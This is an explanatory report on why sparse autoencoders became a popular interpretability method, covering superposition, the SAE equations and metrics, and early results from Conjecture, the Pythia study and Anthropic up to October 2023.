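# Why sparse autoencoders became a popular interpretability method in 2023 and 2024

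## What a sparse autoencoder does and the problem it was meant to solve

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that learns to rewrite the internal activity of a larger network as a short list of active units, many of which people can name. SAEs are used in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a neural network's behaviour by the parts and computations inside it. In late 2022, the field's work on SAEs consisted of a forum report on toy data. By the end of 2024, SAE research was the field's main activity. This report covers why so many researchers turned to one technique within about two years, and how far its results justified the attention.

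### Activations and neurons

A language model such as GPT-4 or Claude predicts the next token of a text, where a token is a word or part of one. These models are transformers, a design that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues described in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) in terms that interpretability researchers still use. The model first turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Each layer reads that vector, computes something from it and adds the result to it. The running total, called the residual stream, equals the original token vector plus the output of every layer so far.

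Attention layers carry information from one token's stream to another's. Multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers work on one token at a time, and they contain the neurons. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream and passes it through a nonlinear function, such as ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. A network's activations at a given point are the numbers it computes there for a given input. The residual stream is a few hundred numbers long in small models and can be tens of thousands long in large ones. A single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has numbers.

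Anyone who can run the model can easily record its activations, but they are hard to interpret because nobody assigned the numbers a meaning. Training only adjusted the weights to improve the model's predictions.

Studying single neurons is the obvious way to start interpreting a neural network, and it sometimes works but often fails. Some neurons in image models respond to curves and little else. But *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text. Someone who sees this neuron fire learns very little about what the model is doing. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and a unit that responds to one thing monosemantic.

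### Features as directions

The standard explanation of polysemantic neurons rests on an assumption about how networks store information. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call it the linear representation hypothesis and split it into two claims. The first is that activations break down into features, properties of the input that one can understand separately. The second is that each feature has its own direction in the space of activations. If feature $i$ has direction $d_i$ and is present with strength $a_i$, the activation is the sum

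$$x = a_1 d_1 + a_2 d_2 + a_3 d_3 + \dots$$

The best-known evidence that concepts add comes from word vectors, where the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, ran a similar check on images. They fed a vision model a picture of an elephant, a picture of a pink ball and a picture of both, and the first two activations added up to something close to the third. Over ten examples, the effect was well above chance in the activations and absent in the raw pixels. This shows that some concepts add, but ten examples cannot establish that everything in an activation is a sum of this kind.

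The word "feature" also lacks a firm definition, so researchers began using sparse autoencoders to find features without an agreed test for whether they had found one. Elhage and colleagues considered calling any function of the input a feature, but that would include arbitrary mixtures such as "cat plus car". Restricting the word to properties that people understand would exclude any that a model has discovered and people have not. The group settled on properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, but conceded that this definition was slightly circular and advised against getting attached to it.

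In an MLP layer, the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which is some reason to expect feature directions to line up with individual neurons. The residual stream has no such function. If you rotate the whole stream and rotate the weights that read from it and write to it to match, the model behaves identically, so the stream's individual coordinates have no special status.

Even in MLP layers, features often don't line up with individual neurons. One proposed explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with $n$. The overlap causes interference, because when one feature is active, every feature whose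 direction overlaps with it looks slightly active too. Interference does little harm if features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, because overlapping features are then rarely active together. Korean text and HTTP requests, for example, seldom appear in the same passage, so a network loses little by having them share neurons. Elhage and colleagues got small networks to do this on synthetic data, but said it was very unclear what would carry over to real networks.

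Where the hypothesis holds, polysemantic neurons are unavoidable and the neuron is the wrong unit to study. Bricken and colleagues tried building models without superposition, but the neurons stayed polysemantic even when only one could fire at a time. A small calculation shows why. Suppose a neuron is either on or off, and there are four equally common features A, B, C and D, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts perfectly when A is present and otherwise guesses among three tokens, for an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If it fires for A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. The polysemantic neuron gives better predictions, so training favours it. Superposition is therefore not the only source of polysemantic neurons, and redesigning the model seemed unlikely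 to work. The remaining option was to leave the trained model as it is and work out the directions afterwards.

This means recovering thousands of feature strengths from a few hundred numbers, and in general infinitely many answers fit. Sparsity can make the problem solvable. Compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics, shows that if at most $K$ of $N$ possible features are active at once, on the order of $K \log(N/K)$ measurements are enough to recover them, given suitable directions. But compressed sensing assumes the directions are known, and in a language model they are not. Dictionary learning means finding the directions and the strengths together, so that each data point is a sum of only a few directions.

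Dictionary learning was old by 2022, and so was its use for interpretation. Klindt and colleagues recount that Faruqui and others applied it to word vectors in 2015. Annotators asked to pick the odd word out of a group were right 57% of the time when the groups came from the original vectors and 71% of the time when they came from the sparse version.

### The equations

An SAE does dictionary learning approximately, with a network that has one hidden layer. Its input is an activation vector $x$ of length $n$, from one chosen place in the model. The hidden layer has $m$ units, usually many more than $n$. These units are called latents, and the hope is that each one matches a feature. (Many papers simply call them features, which assumes the answer.) In the version that Bricken and colleagues used, the encoder computes the latents and the decoder rebuilds the activation from them:

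$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big)$$

$$\hat{x} = b_d + W_d\, f(x)$$

The encoder first subtracts $b_d$, a vector that is the same for every input and starts training near the middle of the data, so the latents only have to describe departures from a typical activation. Each row of the matrix $W_e$ corresponds to one latent, and multiplying by that row measures how far the activation points in the latent's direction. The bias $b_e$ shifts the result up or down, so a negative entry works as a threshold. ReLU then sets negative values to zero, which allows a latent to be off.

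The decoder computes the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ as a sum of directions, each multiplied by the value of its latent. Column $i$ of $W_d$ is the direction $d_i$ for latent $i$. Together, the columns form the dictionary, the set of candidate feature directions that the researcher wants to find.

Training adjusts all the weights to make the following loss small, on average over the data:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x)\rVert_1$$

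The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. Minimizing it alone could produce a useless SAE. With $2n$ latents, for instance, the SAE could copy every activation perfectly by giving each coordinate of $x$ one latent for its positive values and another for its negative values, which would explain nothing about the activations. The second term, the L1 penalty, prevents this by penalizing the sum of the sizes of all the latents. The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty relative to the reconstruction error. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains that a high value switches more latents off and degrades the reconstruction, while a low value gives a more accurate copy that is harder to interpret.

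If the SAE halved every latent and doubled every direction, the penalty would drop by half without any change in the reconstruction. Holding each column of $W_d$ at length 1 prevents this.

The loss does not measure whether a latent has a meaning. The SAE receives no labels, text, or information about what the rest of the model does with the activation. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons. After training, a person or another language model names a latent by looking at the passages where it is active and trying to say what they have in common.

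### Three directions in a plane

The smallest case of superposition has three features in two dimensions. Let the directions be unit vectors at 120 degrees to one another:

$$d_1 = (1, 0), \quad d_2 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \quad d_3 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right)$$

Suppose the activation is $(2, 0)$. The natural reading is that feature 1 is present with strength 2 and the others are absent. But the three directions sum to zero, so adding the same amount of each changes nothing:

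$$(2, 0) = (2+t)\,d_1 + t\,d_2 + t\,d_3 \quad \text{for any } t \ge 0$$

With $t = 0.5$ the strengths are $(2.5, 0.5, 0.5)$, and the squared error is zero, as it is with $(2, 0, 0)$. The L1 penalty is lower for $(2, 0, 0)$, because the strengths add up to $2 + 3t$, which is smallest at $t = 0$.

The penalty also pushes latent activations below their true strength, an effect researchers call shrinkage. With only latent 1 active, at size $a$, the loss is $(2-a)^2 + \lambda a$, which is lowest at $a = 2 - \lambda/2$. For $\lambda = 0.2$, that gives 1.9, although the true strength is 2. Shrinkage was one reason Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, replaced the L1 penalty with TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the largest latents.

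So far we have assumed that the strengths can take whatever values are best, but a real SAE has to compute them in one step with its encoder. If the encoder's weights equal the three directions and there are no biases, the input $2d_1$ gives the raw values $(2, -1, -1)$. The negative values are interference, and ReLU sets them to zero, which leaves the correct code, $(2, 0, 0)$.

If features 1 and 2 are both present with strength 1, the activation is $d_1 + d_2 = (\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2})$, the raw values are $(0.5, 0.5, -1)$, and the code is $(0.5, 0.5, 0)$. The right latents are active, but at half their true strength, so the reconstruction is half as long as it should be. This error comes from interference. The overlap between $d_1$ and $d_2$ is $-\tfrac{1}{2}$, so each feature lowers the other's raw value by half its own strength.

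Better weights cannot fully fix this. Write the activation as $(u, v)$. The true strength of feature 1 is $u + v/\sqrt{3}$ when features 1 and 2 are active, and $u - v/\sqrt{3}$ when features 1 and 3 are active. Latent 1 has only one row of weights, which cannot give both answers. More generally, O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) proved in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* that when there are more features than dimensions and two or more features can be active at once, an encoder made of one linear map and one nonlinear function must get some codes wrong, even where compressed sensing guarantees that a slower method would get them right.

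Bricken and colleagues knew that their encoder was an approximation, but they preferred it to classical dictionary learning for two reasons. Classical methods solve a new optimisation problem for every data point, which scales poorly to the billions of data points they wanted to use. They also worried that these methods might be too strong and recover features that the language model itself cannot read. An SAE's encoder resembles an MLP layer, so the two should have similar power to separate features. This argument is reasonable, but it relies on the resemblance rather than a measurement.

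The quick encoder may also make the learned directions worse, as well as the estimated strengths. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) compares SAEs with classical methods on data whose true features are known. The classical methods recovered the features almost perfectly once there were enough dimensions, while SAEs levelled off far below that. SAEs still did worse when their finished dictionaries were given a slow, accurate encoder, which suggests that training with the quick encoder had produced worse directions.

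### What the usual scores measure

Four numbers appear in nearly every SAE paper of the period.

L0 is the number of latents active on an input, averaged over many inputs. In the plane, the code $(2, 0, 0)$ has an L0 of 1 and an L1 of 2, while $(2.5, 0.5, 0.5)$ has an L0 of 3 and an L1 of 3.5. Researchers who want a short list of active latents want a low L0. But L0 changes in whole steps, which give gradient-based training no slope to follow, so the loss uses L1 as a substitute.

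Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction reproduces:

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \mathbb{E}[x]\rVert^2}$$

An SAE that always outputs the average activation scores 0, and a perfect copy scores 1.

Loss recovered measures how well the SAE preserves the parts of the activation that the language model needs. The researcher runs the model with the reconstruction in place of the real activation and records how much worse its predictions become. A reconstruction that does as much damage as replacing the activation with zeros scores 0%, and one that does no damage scores 100%. For example, if the model's loss is 3.0 normally, 4.0 with zeros and 3.21 with the reconstruction, the SAE has recovered 79% of the loss. Bricken and colleagues reported 79% for their main SAE, but warned that zeros may be an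 especially bad baseline, which would make the result look better than it is. An SAE that Gao and colleagues trained at OpenAI on the residual stream of GPT-4 shows how misleading a high score can be. It recovered 98.2% of the loss, but GPT-4 with the reconstruction spliced in predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute.

Dead latents never or almost never activate, though the exact cut-off varies. Bricken and colleagues found that 168 of 4,096 latents did not activate on any of 100 million examples. Gao and colleagues counted a latent as dead after 10 million tokens without activity, and found that up to 90% died when they took no countermeasures. Dead latents waste capacity, and latents that do activate can still be uninterpretable.

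None of the four scores measures whether a latent means anything, so an SAE can score well after learning the wrong directions. In the plane example, suppose the network uses $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$, but its features always occur in pairs of equal strength. An SAE could then learn the three opposite directions, $-d_1$, $-d_2$ and $-d_3$. Since $d_1 + d_2 = -d_3$, and the same holds for the other pairs, every input needs just one latent. Explained variance is 1, loss recovered is 100%, no latent is dead, and L0 is 1, where the true directions would need 2. This SAE is sparser than one that learned the true directions, and it does at least as well on the other three scores. Gao and colleagues describe a more extreme case, in which an infinitely wide SAE could keep a separate latent for every possible activation, reconstruct perfectly with one latent at a time, and reveal no structure.

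These are constructed cases, but trained SAEs can fail in the same way. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained four popular kinds of SAE on artificial 100-dimensional activations built from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them found only 7 to 9% of the true directions, nearly all of them the most frequent ones, while the fourth, TopK, found 43%. A researcher who saw only the explained variance could not have distinguished TopK from the other three. The failure is not inevitable, since TopK recovered almost all the directions when the features were equally common.

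With a real language model, there is no list of true directions to check an SAE's latents against. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single metric for whether an SAE was working, including a measure of total information borrowed from data compression, but found nothing satisfactory. They instead monitored the reconstruction error and how often latents fired, tested ideas on toy data where they knew the answer, and inspected the latents to see whether they made sense.

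## From toy data to language models, 2022 to September 2023

By early 2022, researchers could interpret parts of image models neuron by neuron. In InceptionV1, an image classifier from Google, they had found neurons that detect curves and had used the weights to explain how earlier neurons feed into them. In language models, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues had worked out by hand what the attention layers do in small networks without MLP layers. Adding a single MLP layer stopped this kind of analysis. Bricken and colleagues called a one-layer transformer with an MLP layer the simplest language model they profoundly did not understand.

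Polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, made networks' weights hard to interpret. A weight between two neurons is informative only if both neurons have a clear meaning. If one neuron detects curves and the next detects circles, a positive weight between them shows that the network uses curves as evidence for circles. But one InceptionV1 neuron responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, so a weight into it could relate to either. Vision researchers could often work around such neurons because many others responded to only one thing. Elhage and colleagues reported that neurons with a single meaning seemed to be rare in large language models.

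### Superposition in a toy model

Superposition was already a popular explanation for these neurons, but nobody had clearly shown a neural network doing it. Elhage and colleagues set out to do so in *Toy Models of Superposition*, which Anthropic released in September 2022. Their inputs were lists of $n$ made-up features. Each feature was zero with a fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. A small network had to squeeze the list into $m$ numbers, with $m$ smaller than $n$, and then restore it:

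$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b)$$

Training minimized the squared error, with more weight on features the researchers had marked as important. Column $i$ of $W$ is the direction in which the network stores feature $i$, so anyone can see from the columns which features the network kept and which overlap.

With five features and two dimensions, the number of features the network stored depended on sparsity, or how often each feature was absent. When every feature was always present, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When features were absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. A linear network, without the ReLU, never stored more features than it had dimensions.

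A network with one dimension and two equally important features, each present with probability $p$, shows why sparsity matters. The network could store the first feature and always guess the average for the second, for an expected squared error of $p/3 - p^2/4$. Or it could store the first as a positive number and the second as a negative one. If only one feature is present, ReLU removes the interference and the network reproduces both features exactly. If both are present, say with strengths 0.5 and 0.3, they partly cancel, and the network outputs 0.2 and 0. Both are present with probability $p^2$, and the expected squared error is $p^2/3$.

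Sharing the dimension is therefore better whenever $p$ is below $4/7$. At $p = 1$ it is four times worse than dropping a feature, and at $p = 0.1$ it is about nine times better. As $p$ falls, the best solution switches abruptly from dropping a feature to sharing the dimension. Elhage and colleagues also found these sudden switches in their trained networks and called them phase changes.

Real networks also compute with features, so the group trained another toy model to output the absolute values of 100 features using 40 neurons. When the features were dense, each neuron was dedicated to one feature. As the features became sparser, more neurons became polysemantic, but the network still computed useful approximations.

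These experiments prove that superposition can happen, but they give little evidence of how common it is in language models. Elhage and colleagues argued that their results fit earlier observations of real networks. For example, InceptionV1 has more polysemantic neurons in its later layers, where features are more specific and so presumably rarer. These observations support the theory only weakly because they came before it.

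The paper spread quickly, partly because its experiments were easy to repeat. Researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and the nonprofit Redwood Research reproduced parts of it, as did a PhD student, and Anthropic published their comments alongside the paper. Redwood's follow-up in October, *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022), introduced a variant that was easier to analyse mathematically, and *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) still builds on the same toy models. Researchers had competing ideas about what to study instead of neurons. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022), for example, proposed the regions into which a network's nonlinearities divide its activation space. But the toy models gave people something concrete to look for, because they predicted that features are directions and that there are more of them than dimensions.

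The claim that features are directions also survived a test on a transformer that Martin Wattenberg, one of the paper's authors, and other colleagues had trained to predict moves in the board game Othello. A small nonlinear network could read the state of the board from the transformer's activations, but linear probes, which can only read directions, could not. Chris Olah, another author, argued that the model might still use directions, but for different features than the probes had looked for. Neel Nanda, an independent researcher, then found those features. The model predicts moves for both players, and it represents whether a piece belongs to the player whose turn it is, rather than whether it is black or white. Linear probes could read the board once he trained them to make this distinction.

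### Why Anthropic gave up on models without superposition

Elhage and colleagues described three strategies for dealing with superposition. Researchers could build models without it, find the feature directions in an ordinary model, or change a model just enough to make those directions easier to find. Ideally, any of these would produce a full list of a model's features, which the group hoped would help show that the model is safe.

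All three approaches looked hard to apply to large models. A penalty on the hidden activations removed superposition from the toy networks but raised their loss. The group expected it to hurt real models' performance badly, because superposition lets a network act like a much bigger one. Finding the feature directions after training would not affect the model's performance, but nobody knew how many features to look for, and the computation was daunting. For a large model, it would mean splitting a table of millions of neurons by billions of tokens into perhaps a thousand times as many directions as neurons.

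Anthropic's researchers initially thought the first strategy, building a model without superposition, might work. Even a weak model of this kind would have been valuable, because its neurons would have given them a known set of features to test other methods against. But their attempts went badly. Softmax linear units, a new activation function that Anthropic had tried earlier in 2022, made some neurons easier to interpret but apparently made others harder. Adam Jermyn, then an independent researcher, and two colleagues trained toy networks that were fully monosemantic without any increase in loss, but later work suggested that this was possible only for the task they had chosen.

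In the most extreme attempt, described in the previous section, only one neuron could fire at a time, and the neurons still became polysemantic because sharing a neuron between features gave better predictions. Sharing has this advantage under cross-entropy, the loss used to train language models. If we score the earlier four-feature example by squared error instead, the neuron that fires only for A leaves an error of $\tfrac{2}{3}$ on three quarters of the inputs, and the shared neuron leaves an error of $\tfrac{1}{2}$ on all of them. Both average $\tfrac{1}{2}$, so training would not favor the shared neuron. SAEs are trained on squared error, so Bricken and colleagues did not expect this effect to make SAE latents polysemantic. This example and the failed experiments persuaded Anthropic to stop looking for an architecture that prevents polysemanticity, although an example with one neuron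 and four features doesn't prove that none exists.

### Sparse codes before 2022

Other fields had studied how to find the directions afterwards for decades. In the 1990s, the neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field developed sparse coding as a theory of the visual cortex, in which a few active neurons out of many represent each image. Elhage and colleagues point out that interpretability researchers reversed the role of the neurons. They treat a language model's neurons as dense data and look for a sparse code behind them, whereas in neuroscience the neurons are the sparse code.

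Language researchers had picked up the method by 2015. In *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations*, Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2015) turned word vectors of 300 numbers into vectors of 3,000, of which 91% were zero. Their loss was the squared error plus an L1 penalty, as in an SAE, with a small extra penalty on the size of the dictionary. They optimized each word's code directly, without an encoder. People did better with the sparse vectors in the odd-one-out test described earlier, where four words scored high on one dimension and the fifth scored low. Using the sparse vectors as inputs also improved scores on other language tasks by 4.2 points on average.

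Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, came even closer to the later idea of superposition. The word "tie" can mean a piece of clothing, a drawn match or an action, but a standard word vector has to cover all three. They showed that the vector is roughly a weighted sum of the vectors that the separate senses would have had:

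$$v_{\text{tie}} \approx \alpha_1 v_{\text{tie1}} + \alpha_2 v_{\text{tie2}} + \alpha_3 v_{\text{tie3}}$$

Under their model of how text arises, each weight is the share of the word's uses that have that sense. They tested this by merging random pairs of unrelated words into artificial ambiguous words and retraining the vectors. With 1,000 pairs, the average cosine similarity (where 1 means the same direction) between the new vectors and the predicted sums was 0.91 for one common type of word vector and 0.72 for another.

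The sum alone is not enough to recover the senses, because infinitely many sets of vectors add up to $v_{\text{tie}}$. Arora and colleagues solved this by requiring each word to use only a few directions from a shared dictionary of about 2,000. A "clothing" direction then has to help represent "shoe" and "jacket" as well as "tie". SAEs rely on the same constraint. *xSense* (2018) had already used a sparse autoencoder to separate the senses in word vectors.

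Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, learned one dictionary for all 12 layers of BERT, a transformer language model from Google. In the lowest layer, one of the dictionary's directions responded to every sense of the word "left", but by layer 4 it had nearly separated the verb, meaning "departed", from the other senses. A simple classifier that used only this direction's strength identified the verb with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 96.5, compared with 96.3 for a BERT model trained specifically to label parts of speech. Other directions responded to strings of adjectives, or to measurements followed by a conversion, such as "56 inches (140 cm)".

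By 2021 there was a published method for finding readable directions in a transformer, but safety researchers made little use of it, partly because some of them had missed the earlier work. The first version of *Toy Models of Superposition* traced the idea to polysemantic neurons and did not mention Arora in its history of superposition. A later version called Arora's work the earliest reference its authors knew of, added a section on sparse coding, and thanked two colleagues for pointing out work they had overlooked. The aims of the earlier work were probably another reason. Faruqui and Arora wanted better word vectors, and Yun and colleagues offered a visualization tool, whereas *Toy Models of Superposition* presented dictionary learning as the way past an obstacle to understanding what a whole network computes.

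### The Conjecture report

Three months later, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge (2022), at the London AI safety start-up Conjecture, tried a very simple version of the second strategy in *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. They built artificial activations from random directions, with twice as many features as dimensions. Some features were more common than others, and some tended to occur together. They then trained an SAE with an L1 penalty on these activations and checked whether it had found the original directions.

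They measured this with the mean max cosine similarity. For each true direction $g_i$, it takes the most similar learned direction $d_j$, and then it averages over all $N$ true directions:

$$\mathrm{MMCS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_j \, \cos(g_i, d_j)$$

A score of 1 means that the SAE found every feature. In the earlier example, the SAE learned $-d_1$, $-d_2$ and $-d_3$ instead of the true directions. Its reconstruction is perfect, but each true direction is at 60 degrees to its nearest match, so the score is only 0.5. However, learned directions that are duplicates or match nothing do not affect the score.

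The SAE recovered the true features almost completely. Sharkey and colleagues had not expected this, because an SAE could have reconstructed the data well with the wrong directions. Recovery required an L1 penalty between about 0.03 and 0.3, which is a wide range. The score also declined only slowly as the dictionary grew to eight times the number of true features. This was encouraging because nobody knows how many true features a language model has.

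Sharkey and colleagues' toy data were fairly easy, however. The data had a sixteenth as many features per dimension as those on which most of Korznikov and colleagues' SAEs later failed. Sharkey and colleagues listed the small amount of superposition among the reasons real activations might behave differently from the toy data.

SAEs trained on a language model behaved differently from those trained on toy data. With a real model there are no true directions to compare against, so the group had used the toy data to look for indirect signs of good settings. The settings that worked best there were those where dead latents were just about to appear, where the losses stayed flat as the penalty changed, and where SAEs of different sizes agreed on their directions. The last sign assumes that there is only one correct dictionary but many incorrect ones. The group then trained SAEs on the MLP activations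 of a six-layer language model. Even the largest SAEs had no dead latents, no setting was clearly best, and SAEs of different sizes often learned quite different directions.

One possible reading was that a model with a 256-dimensional residual stream had more than 100,000 features. If so, extracting the features of a large model might cost more than training it. Sharkey and colleagues wrote that building models without superposition, a strategy Anthropic would later abandon, was starting to look more attractive.

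They published the results anyway, labelled as preliminary, so that others could start work. Sharkey later estimated that this had saved the field between 0.1 and 4 months. He regretted giving the figure of 100,000, which many readers took too seriously despite the caveats. He also admitted that the group had mistakenly divided the L1 penalty in the loss by the number of latents, which weakened the penalty in larger SAEs and made good settings harder to find.

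In April 2023, the group posted a short update on a much smaller language model, with a layer of 64 MLP neurons. This time the plots looked much more like those from the toy data. The group estimated, very tentatively, that the layer had between 512 and 1,024 features, of which about 600 were easy to label. One feature responded to the full stop after "Mr", "Mrs" or "Dr". The group suspected that their first SAEs on a real model had not been trained for long enough.

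Conjecture's code was proprietary, so other people rewrote it. Hoagy Cunningham and Logan Riggs Smith reproduced the toy results in June 2023 and released their code, and Robert Huben did a separate partial replication. Smith then found readable latents in an MLP layer of a six-layer model, including one for dollar signs in LaTeX equations, and moved on to the residual stream. Cunningham had scores for the latents by mid-July.

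### A score for readability

Those scores came from a method that Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had published that spring to explain neurons. Two members of the OpenAI team, Jeffrey Wu and Dan Mossing, had been among the people who reproduced the toy models of superposition. The method uses one language model to describe a unit and then tests whether the description predicts when the unit is active. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, applied it to SAE latents as follows:

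1. They recorded each latent's activation on 50,000 text fragments of 64 tokens and rescaled the values to whole numbers from 0 to 10.
2. They gave GPT-4 five of the 20 fragments with the highest activations, and asked it to describe what the latent responds to.
3. They gave GPT-3.5 the description and ten new fragments, without the activations. Five of the fragments activated the latent strongly and five were random. GPT-3.5 had to guess the activation on every token.
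4. They calculated the correlation between the guesses and the real activations, which became the latent's score.

A score of 1 means that the guesses rise and fall exactly with the latent, and 0 means that the description is useless. These are the results for the first five latents of one SAE, on layer 1 of the residual stream:

| GPT-4's description, abridged | Score |
|---|---|
| Parts of names, especially last names | 0.33 |
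| Actions performed by a subject or object | −0.11 |
| The letter W and words that begin with it | 0.55 |
| The number 5 and, more weakly, names and some nouns | 0.57 |
| Legal terms and court cases | 0.19 |

The order of latents in an SAE is arbitrary, so this sample is less flattering than the hand-picked examples often used in interpretability papers. Some descriptions work fairly well, and one is worse than having no description.

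Having a score made a big difference because a small team could now rate hundreds of latents without reading them, and could rate other methods in the same way. Before that, Yun and colleagues had mostly had to argue from examples, and the Conjecture group had no way to tell whether its SAEs had worked on a real model. But the score measures whether GPT-4 can describe a unit, and a unit can be easy to describe even if the model doesn't use it.

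The procedure also has technical weaknesses. Ten fragments contain only 640 tokens, and the latent is known to be very active on half of them, which makes guessing easier. Scores were much lower when Cunningham and colleagues used only random fragments, although the SAEs still beat the alternatives, especially in early layers. GPT-4 also received only the text that activates a latent, not information about the latent's effect on the output. This is a disadvantage in late layers, where that effect is often the best explanation.

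### SAEs on Pythia

The models were Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, which have 70 million and 410 million parameters and come from EleutherAI, a nonprofit that releases open models. Cunningham and colleagues mostly studied the residual stream, which is 512 numbers long in the smaller model and 1,024 in the larger one. Their SAE was simpler than the one described in the previous section because it used the same weights for encoding and decoding and had no decoder bias. They trained on 5 to 50 million activations, and a run took less than an hour on a single graphics card, so almost anyone in the field could afford one.

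They compared the latents with four other sets of directions: the stream's own coordinates, random directions, and the directions found by principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis (ICA). PCA finds the directions along which the data vary most, while ICA looks for directions whose values are statistically independent. In the early layers of Pythia-70M, the SAE latents scored far higher than any of these. The lead shrank with depth. At layer 4 the SAE was about level with ICA, and in the final layer it was barely better than the alternatives.

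An SAE latent is off on most inputs, while a PCA direction is active on about half of them, so the comparison might have been unfair. The group therefore limited PCA and ICA to their strongest directions on each input, keeping as many as the SAE used on average. This removed only a small part of the gap.

Cunningham and colleagues also found that SAEs with fewer latents than the residual stream has dimensions scored about as well for readability as larger ones. The larger ones reconstructed the activations more accurately, so they explained more of the model at the same level of readability. But a high score can't be evidence of superposition, because an SAE can get one without having more features than the stream has dimensions. The trade-off between sparsity and accuracy was also smooth, with no point at which the SAE seemed to have found the right number of latents. They took this as some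 evidence that there is no single correct decomposition.

To find out whether the model uses these directions, they changed them and watched the output. One test used sentences such as "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", which the model should complete with "Bob". They ran the model on this sentence and on a version with another name, such as "Vanessa", in place of "Bob". Then they moved chosen latents in the first run to the values they had in the second. If $c_j$ is the strength of latent $j$ in the first run, $\bar{c}_j$ its strength in the second and $f_j$ its direction, the edited activation is

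$$x' = x + \sum_{j \in F} (\bar{c}_j - c_j)\, f_j$$

where $F$ is the set of latents they chose to change. An automated search ranked the latents by how much each edit moved the model's predictions towards those for the second sentence. In layer 11 of Pythia-410M, editing SAE latents achieved a given shift with fewer and smaller changes than editing PCA directions. An autoencoder trained without the sparsity penalty had no such advantage, so the benefit did come from sparsity. This was one well-studied task, however, and PCA was the only established method in the comparison.

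They also studied individual latents. One was active almost only on apostrophes, and removing it mainly lowered the probability the model gave to "s" as the next token, as in "let's". Another, in the last layer, was active inside brackets and raised the probability of a closing bracket. The group switched off latents in earlier layers one at a time to find which ones fed into it. The hand analysis of vision models had traced connections between neurons in the same way. Here the approach worked with latents in the residual stream of a language model, where individual coordinates were no easier to interpret than random directions.

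The SAEs lost a lot of information. When the group replaced the activations in layer 2 of Pythia-70M with the SAE's reconstruction, perplexity rose from 25 to 40, roughly the difference between choosing among 25 equally likely tokens and choosing among 40. The SAEs also had trouble with MLP layers, where many latents died. In an SAE with twice as many latents as neurons, sometimes fewer than half were active enough to score.

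### Two teams with one starting point

A few weeks later, in October 2023, Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity*, in which Bricken and colleagues also reported readable latents from an SAE with an L1 penalty. The two teams had worked separately. Anthropic trained its own one-layer model and studied its MLP neurons, where Cunningham and colleagues had struggled. It used at least 160 times as many activations to train its SAEs as the other team had used for the Pythia SAEs. It also gave the encoder and decoder separate weights and restarted latents that had died during training, which the other team had only planned to do. Both teams used OpenAI's scoring method, though Anthropic replaced GPT-4 with its own model, Claude. Both also changed latents to test the effect on the model's predictions.

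Each team was pleased to discover the other's work and treated it as a form of replication. That is reasonable for the results. The teams used different models, layers and code, so a bug or a quirk of one model is unlikely to explain what both saw.

The Pythia and Anthropic teams did not develop the idea entirely independently. Sharkey supervised the Pythia project, which built directly on his report. In that report, Sharkey and colleagues thanked Trenton Bricken, the lead author of Anthropic's paper, for his comments. By June 2023, Bricken had reproduced the report's toy results at Anthropic. Bricken and colleagues wrote that Anthropic had been exploring SAEs as one of several approaches, and credited Sharkey and colleagues for concentrating on them.

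## Anthropic's one-layer demonstration, October 2023

Cunningham and colleagues had studied several layers of two language models. Bricken and colleagues, whose paper came out on 4 October 2023, examined a single layer of a tiny model in far more detail. This result led many researchers to take up SAEs. *The Story So Far*, a later retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten, calls it the field's "first big breakthrough".

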